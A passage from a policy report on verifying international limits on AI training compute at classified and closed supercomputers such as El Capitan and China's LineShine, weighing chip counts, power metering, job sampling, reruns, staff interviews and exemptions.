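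It is harder to check who receives a model's weights than what the model was trained on, because copying a file leaves little evidence. But knowing who received the weights can still expose a false declaration. If a project promised a model for university chemists and only a company or a ministry received it, the declaration was misleading, whatever data the model was trained on. Companies also have legitimate claims to what these projects produce. MeriTalk says Genesis teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them.

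Genesis-Science-1 passes this test because anyone will be able to download it. But a host could publish a small model and keep a larger one from the same project secret. The release accounts only for the published model's computing, so the comparison with the job log matters.

### Does AI for science make hiding easier?

A declared AI-for-science program arguably makes a general-purpose training run easier to hide. A laboratory that claims to run only simulations has to explain any machine-learning software, low-precision arithmetic or checkpoints the size of a language model's, all of which are normal at a laboratory that declares AI work. Such a laboratory may also employ engineers from AI companies and hold copies of commercial models for ordinary research. Classifiers that separate training from simulation lose most of their value, because the laboratory has already declared that it trains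 models. A host hiding a run could even tell the truth about everything except the data and the size of the model.

The opposing argument is that a declared training run is easier to check than a simulation, because its data set, number of steps and finished weights have to agree with each other and with the node-hours. Projects that train models openly also create a record. The Department of Energy (2026), in its call for contributors, asks that models contributed to its open-model programme have "transparent provenance". A laboratory that rarely trained models had no reason to keep a list of them.

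The two sides disagree mainly about what the host has to declare. A host that can list a whole project as "AI for science" can put almost anything under that label. If it has to list each large training run with its parameters, data and training compute, hiding a run would require a false entry or leave an unexplained gap in the node-hours. INCITE's fact sheets don't require these details, so a reader has to guess how much of a project's time was spent on training.

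For runs above 10^25 FLOP, the second argument is stronger at open centres today, because the known scientific models are far smaller. A host claiming that a protein model needed 10^25 FLOP would have to justify that figure to other biologists. This will get easier as scientific models grow. Argonne's planned centre could do 10^25 FLOP in a day and a half, and if its users routinely train models of that size, the size of a run will no longer be suspicious in itself.

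## Inspecting classified and closed machines

The checks described so far use award lists, job logs, software records and samples of training data. Open centres publish some of these and would probably show an inspector the rest. A nuclear weapons laboratory would show a foreign inspector almost none of them, and Chinese centres decide for themselves what outsiders learn about their machines.

### El Capitan and its open companion

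El Capitan serves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Its hardware and general purpose are public. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* gives its peak speed as 2.79 exaflop/s and its purpose as simulation for "stockpile stewardship", which means keeping warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new TOP500 list* also lists fusion energy, materials research and conventional weapon design among its uses. Scientists from Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, use the machine too, according to Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025).

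Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* that Livermore officials planned to move El Capitan onto their classified network in mid-March 2025. They had done the same with Sequoia after researchers ran record simulations on it, according to *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*. Frontier has a public list of projects, but El Capitan does not.

The three weapons laboratories also train language models, and over about a year they built a prototype by federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the parameters, which the software averages. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that researchers tested the training software on El Capitan. Si Hammond, an NNSA programme director, says the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified data. An inspector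 who found a language model in training on El Capitan might therefore be looking at legitimate work on data that nobody could show them. Counting the node-hours at one laboratory would also underestimate the size of a federated run.

El Capitan has an unclassified companion, Tuolumne, with the same chips. Livermore Computing lists Tuolumne's peak as 288.9 petaflop/s, about a tenth of El Capitan's. At 32% utilisation, Tuolumne could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 77 days, so verifiers shouldn't ignore it. Scientists use it for open research, so verifiers could check it much as they would check Frontier.

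Like Livermore, Los Alamos will be a closed site of this kind. NNSA (2026) has announced two more supercomputers for it, Mission and Vision, both using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips.

### What outsiders know about the Chinese machines

China submitted no Linpack results to the TOP500 between 2019 and LineShine's debut in June 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026). During those years, Chinese centres kept the successor to the Sunway TaihuLight and newer machines in the Tianhe series off the list. Foreign researchers learned about them mostly from scientific papers, such as the one on BaGuaLu, which is also how they know about CNIS, another exascale machine.

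LineShine shows how much a benchmark entry can add to what is publicly known about a machine. Before June, its builders had claimed a speed of 2 exaflop/s, but outsiders couldn't confirm it. TOP500 then listed the machine for the first time, with its core count, power draw, network and builder. The list describes the processor as custom and Chinese but doesn't name its maker, so a verifier wouldn't know which company to ask for delivery or repair records to check against the host's account.

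Prizes also encourage teams to publish. One team used LineShine to calculate the behaviour of 200 million silicon atoms and became a finalist for the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, a major award in high-performance computing, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). Papers like this show that the software works at full scale, but they cover the team's best runs, which may last only hours, and do not show who used the machine during the rest of the year.

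China's own rankings seem incomplete too. LineShine led the country's TOP100 list in November with 4.5 times the speed of the 2025 leader, so the 2025 leader must have reached only about 0.49 exaflop/s. The largest Chinese machines were probably missing from the 2025 list.

The TOP500 covers even less of China's AI computing. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese systems on the November list. An official quoted by Global Times said the country's "intelligent computing capacity" reached 2,592 exaflop/s in September. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine provides about 0.4% of it.

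### Ten methods applied to two machines

Wasil and colleagues group their ten verification methods by the cooperation they require. A state can use five of them on its own, three require access to a site, and two require special features in the chips. They had AI data centres in mind, so some of the methods work poorly at a known supercomputer.

| Method | El Capitan | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Site already known; could reveal new buildings | Same |
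| Whistleblowers | Staff risk prosecution for revealing secrets | Staff would have to contradict their own government |
| Energy monitoring | Total power only | Total power only |
| Customs data | Could help track imported AMD chips | Little use for Chinese-made chips |
| Financial intelligence | Little use, since the government pays | Same |
| Data centre inspections | Very useful, but the site is secret | Very useful if China agrees |
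| Chip factory inspections | Could limit the number of undeclared chips | Chip maker not named |
| AI developer inspections | Developers work with classified data | Possible for open research teams |
| Chip location tracking | Would reveal chips moved elsewhere, but needs a signal from a classified site | Would need new features in Chinese chips |
| Reporting by the chips | Needs a signal from a classified site | Would need new features in Chinese chips |

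Chips that report how they are being used have one commercial precedent. NVIDIA sold graphics cards with software that detected whether the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Similar software might recognise AI training, but it would have to work on chips owned by a government determined to defeat it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can already verify some kinds of agreement, such as one to pool resources for a shared goal. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. By this reasoning, a supercomputer that several states ran together would be easier to check than a national one, because the partners could see how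 it was used.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are hopeful about the long run in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the methods they list need years of development, but they argue that inspectors with more access to a site can often do without the missing technology. This is a good answer for a commercial data centre, but it fails at a weapons laboratory, where the host can't give inspectors that access.

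One of the more promising proposals is to limit the data that can enter or leave a small group of chips, perhaps 128, so that the group can run finished models but can't join a large training run. This suits supercomputers badly because large simulations also need fast links between thousands of nodes, so the limit would stop the work El Capitan was built for.

A treaty that defined AI chips as GPUs and similar accelerators would miss LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, which consists entirely of CPUs and has trained AI models at more than an exaflop/s. This is a problem for proposals that treat AI chips and other chips differently. Scher and Thiergart expect verifiers to separate "AI chips" from other chips and leave the others alone, as US export controls do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists running non-AI work on ordinary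 CPUs as one way for a host to keep it separate.

### Managed access

Inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical sites that hold secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The host can't refuse, but the treaty's "managed access" rules let it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical tests to checking for banned substances. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random and see only those. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

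The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar arrangements at nuclear sites, partly to keep its inspections from spreading knowledge useful for making weapons. Its inspectors rely on seals with unique identifiers that show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors can read the agency's measuring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, so the devices don't have to send readings over a network the owner distrusts.

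New START, a US–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, provided for 18 inspections a year. Much of the inspectors' work was confirming how many warheads a missile carried, which did not require learning how the warheads worked.

Covering equipment, choosing rooms at random and counting would all work in a computer hall. Logging off the computers wouldn't, because they are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant, but here the inspectors need to find out what they are doing. A laboratory can also detect a banned substance without learning anything else about the plant, but nobody has a test that reveals only whether a machine has been training a large model.

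A verifier could still build an inspection from the published proposals, starting with what a weapons laboratory would find easiest to accept.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. At a known supercomputer, the count would show whether the host had added undeclared hardware next to the declared machine.

A host would need a lot of extra hardware for a training run large enough to matter. At 32% utilisation, one of El Capitan's MI300A chips does about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so reaching the EU threshold in that time would take about 4,100 chips, or roughly 1,000 nodes. An inspector allowed to walk through the building would have a good chance of noticing the extra nodes.

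Livermore would almost certainly refuse cameras in the hall, and it wouldn't let foreign inspectors open nodes that had processed weapons data. It could instead cover its screens and labels, let the inspectors count the cabinets, and have its own staff open a small sample of nodes that the inspectors picked. If a tenth of the nodes differed from the declaration, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. The inspectors could then seal the cabinets and check the seals on the next visit.

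Broken chips complicate the count, because hardware that has held classified data doesn't leave the site intact. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* reports that when Livermore retired Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor, staff had its boards and processors shredded and its flash memory ground to powder. A host could therefore move chips elsewhere and claim to have shredded them. Inspectors could ask to count the parts as they went into the shredder, much as New START inspectors confirmed the elimination of weapons.

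LineShine's node count is already public, but it is harder to find out how many other LX2 processors exist. That would require inspecting the factory, and China would first have to name the manufacturer.

### Reconciling the hours

Once the verifier knows how many chips there are, the host has to account for how the chips' time is used. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. El Capitan's 11,520 nodes could provide about 101 million node-hours a year. The table gives the largest training run that would fit in the unverified share of a year's node-hours.

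| Share of hours unverified | Largest run at 32% utilisation | Largest run at 55% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 22% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10% | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2% | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The 22% row shows the share of Frontier's year that its published awards and estimates leave unexplained. A gap of that size, which is normal at an open centre, would be enough on El Capitan for a run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York. To rule out a run at the EU threshold, the verifier would have to confirm about 98% of the hours, or nearly 99% if it assumed 55% utilisation.

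A weapons laboratory would refuse to hand over its job log because, even without program names, the size and timing of jobs could suggest which warhead the scientists were working on and how intensively. The laboratory might agree to provide a ledger listing only the node count, duration and broad category of each job, and to seal the full log each day with a cryptographic hash. The ledger would be a useful declaration, but the verifier would still have to check the categories.

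### Metering the power

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the operations a site performed from its electricity use. They multiply power by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, and add up the result over time. But the number of operations per unit of energy depends on what the chips are doing, so the verifier gets a list of possibilities, and the host has to account for one of them.

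The table shows the possibilities for one day on the whole of El Capitan, which differ widely. The figure for a simulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory is based on the machine's score on the HPCG benchmark (17.41 petaflop/s).

| Type of work | Operations in one day |
|---|---|
| Simulation at HPCG speed | 1.5 × 10^21 (64-bit) |
| Matrix arithmetic at Linpack speed | 1.6 × 10^23 (64-bit) |
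| AI training at 32% utilisation | 1.25 × 10^24 (16-bit) |

AI training performs more than 800 times as many operations as the slowest simulation, but the power draw would differ far less, judging by the tests on Frontier's GPUs. The verifier therefore can't usefully estimate training compute from a meter reading without knowing the type of work.

The laboratory would object to high-frequency power readings leaving the site, because researchers can sometimes identify a program from its power use. Inspectors could instead read the meters on site, as the IAEA does, perhaps taking only daily totals. The host could open a random sample of the meters beforehand to make sure they recorded nothing else.

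To be safe, the verifier assumes that the chips worked efficiently, so an honest host with inefficient programs seems to have done more computing than it can account for. Baker and colleagues propose giving such hosts technical help to run more efficiently, perhaps for a fee, since the host would save on electricity. That could work for AI training, but it wouldn't help much with simulations, whose speed is limited by memory, and Livermore wouldn't let foreign engineers tune its weapons codes.

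### Sampling the jobs

The ledger's categories need an independent check. If inspectors could examine the machine at random moments, a small sample would be enough. A run at the EU threshold would take about 2.2% of El Capitan's node-hours in a year, so 135 randomly chosen node-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run.

The inspectors would then have to recognise a training run. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying workloads by power use alone will probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if the verifier could temporarily see the code to collect correctly labelled examples. The laboratory would refuse to show weapons codes, but it could run unclassified simulations on Tuolumne, which has the same chips as the classified machine, while inspectors recorded the power and network traffic. These examples would be less reliable than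 recordings of the real codes, because the laboratory would choose them.

Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. These recordings could reveal much more than power readings, including what kind of program was running. On El Capitan they would also contain weapons data, so the laboratory could keep them and send the verifier only their hashes. The verifier could later choose a few recordings for an on-site computer to analyse. If each side supplied a computer and they compared the results, neither would have to trust the other's chips. Recording everything on a machine this large would take an enormous amount of storage, so the taps would probably have to record only at random moments.

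False alarms are much harder to resolve at a closed site. Suppose the test wrongly labels 1% of simulations as training. With 135 samples a year, an honest laboratory would have at least one false alarm in about three years out of four. At Oak Ridge, staff could open the program and settle the question. Livermore couldn't show the program to a foreign inspector, so it could only insist that it had done nothing wrong.

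A mismatch could come from a software bug, a faulty chip or a hidden run, and the verifier can't tell which from the alarm alone. If the verifier treats each mismatch as a violation, the agreement won't last long, but if it accepts "malfunction" every time, the host can explain away any violation. The two sides could reduce the problem by first testing the system on work they both know, to learn how often it fails. They would also need to agree in advance what more the host must show after each successive alarm.

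### Rerunning a sample

The strongest check on a declared job is to repeat part of it. Baker and colleagues describe how to do this for AI training. The host keeps checkpoints, the verifier picks a stretch between two of them, and a trusted computer repeats the training from the earlier one. If the result matches the later checkpoint, the host probably did the work it declared. Simulations also save their state, so the same method could work for them.

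Supercomputers don't always give exactly the same answer twice, because the order in which thousands of processors add their results can change the rounding. In a simulation of turbulent flow, these small differences grow until two runs look different. A rerun to check such a simulation would therefore have to cover only a short stretch of it, and the two sides would need to agree on how closely the results should match.

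A weapons laboratory wouldn't send its codes and data to a data centre in a neutral country, so the rerun would have to take place on site, on a computer that reported only whether the results matched. Judging by what happened to Sierra, a computer that has processed weapons data can't leave the laboratory. The host could inspect the verifier's equipment beforehand, but the verifier couldn't take it home afterwards to check for tampering. The verifier could bring several identical machines, let the host choose one and take the rest back, but it still couldn't check what happened to the one left behind.

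A matching rerun only confirms that a declared job is genuine. It can't reveal a job missing from the ledger, so inspectors first have to check that the ledger accounts for all the machine's computing hours.

### Interviews with staff

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, many of whom would know something that contradicts a false declaration. In their design, the host regularly sends employees on short visits to a building that the verifier controls. Since everyone goes, the host can't tell who reported something.

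Weapons scientists are not allowed to discuss their work with foreigners, and a government would be reluctant to leave them alone with a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on the questions inspectors may ask. An employee could then say whether the machine had trained a general-purpose language model above the threshold without saying anything about warheads. The method depends on enough staff knowing about the run and being willing to report their own government, which people who chose to work on nuclear weapons may be reluctant to do.

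### Exempting weapons laboratories

The usual argument for exempting these sites is that no nuclear state would sign a treaty that let rivals into its weapons laboratories. Another is that weapons codes contain knowledge that other treaties are meant to keep from spreading, and a verification system that leaked it could do more harm than a hidden training run. Such exemptions are common. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US agreement with the IAEA on wider inspections lets Washington exclude activities of direct national security significance.

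The IAEA exclusion is a weaker precedent than it looks. It does little harm to the agency's work, because the United States is known to have nuclear weapons and the agency isn't trying to show otherwise. An agreement to limit training, however, would apply to the exempt laboratory's own government. If El Capitan were exempt, the United States could run a training job the size of GPT-4's there in 16 days. That would matter a great deal under a treaty with a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but little under one aimed only at the largest commercial runs.

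If the exemption covers a whole site, the host can enlarge it by installing new machines there. An exemption for a fixed number of declared chips would leave a known amount of computing uninspected, about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year for El Capitan, or 7.8 × 10^26 at 55% utilisation. The laboratory would have to accept a count of its chips but would not have to disclose anything about its jobs. When a new machine arrived, the laboratory would have to give up some existing capacity or accept inspections.

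Other states would ask for the same allowance. An exemption the size of El Capitan would allow China secret capacity equal to four machines like LineShine, its top-ranked supercomputer. Exempt sites could also work together, as the three weapons laboratories have already done on a small scale. A treaty would therefore need to limit each state's total exempt capacity.

The alternative is to keep large-scale AI training out of secret sites, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Livermore could do its general-purpose training on Tuolumne under inspection and reserve El Capitan for simulation and small models. This would remove most of the laboratory's need to train large models in secret, but it would still be able to do so. It would also conflict with NNSA's plan to train models on classified data, which can't move to an open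 machine.

An exemption is harder to justify in domestic law, because the United States has auditors with the clearances to read El Capitan's job log, and they could confirm to Congress that no run had crossed a threshold. A treaty partner might trust that statement more if the auditors answered to a body independent of NNSA, and if their report was consistent with the chip count and electricity readings, which the partner could check for itself.
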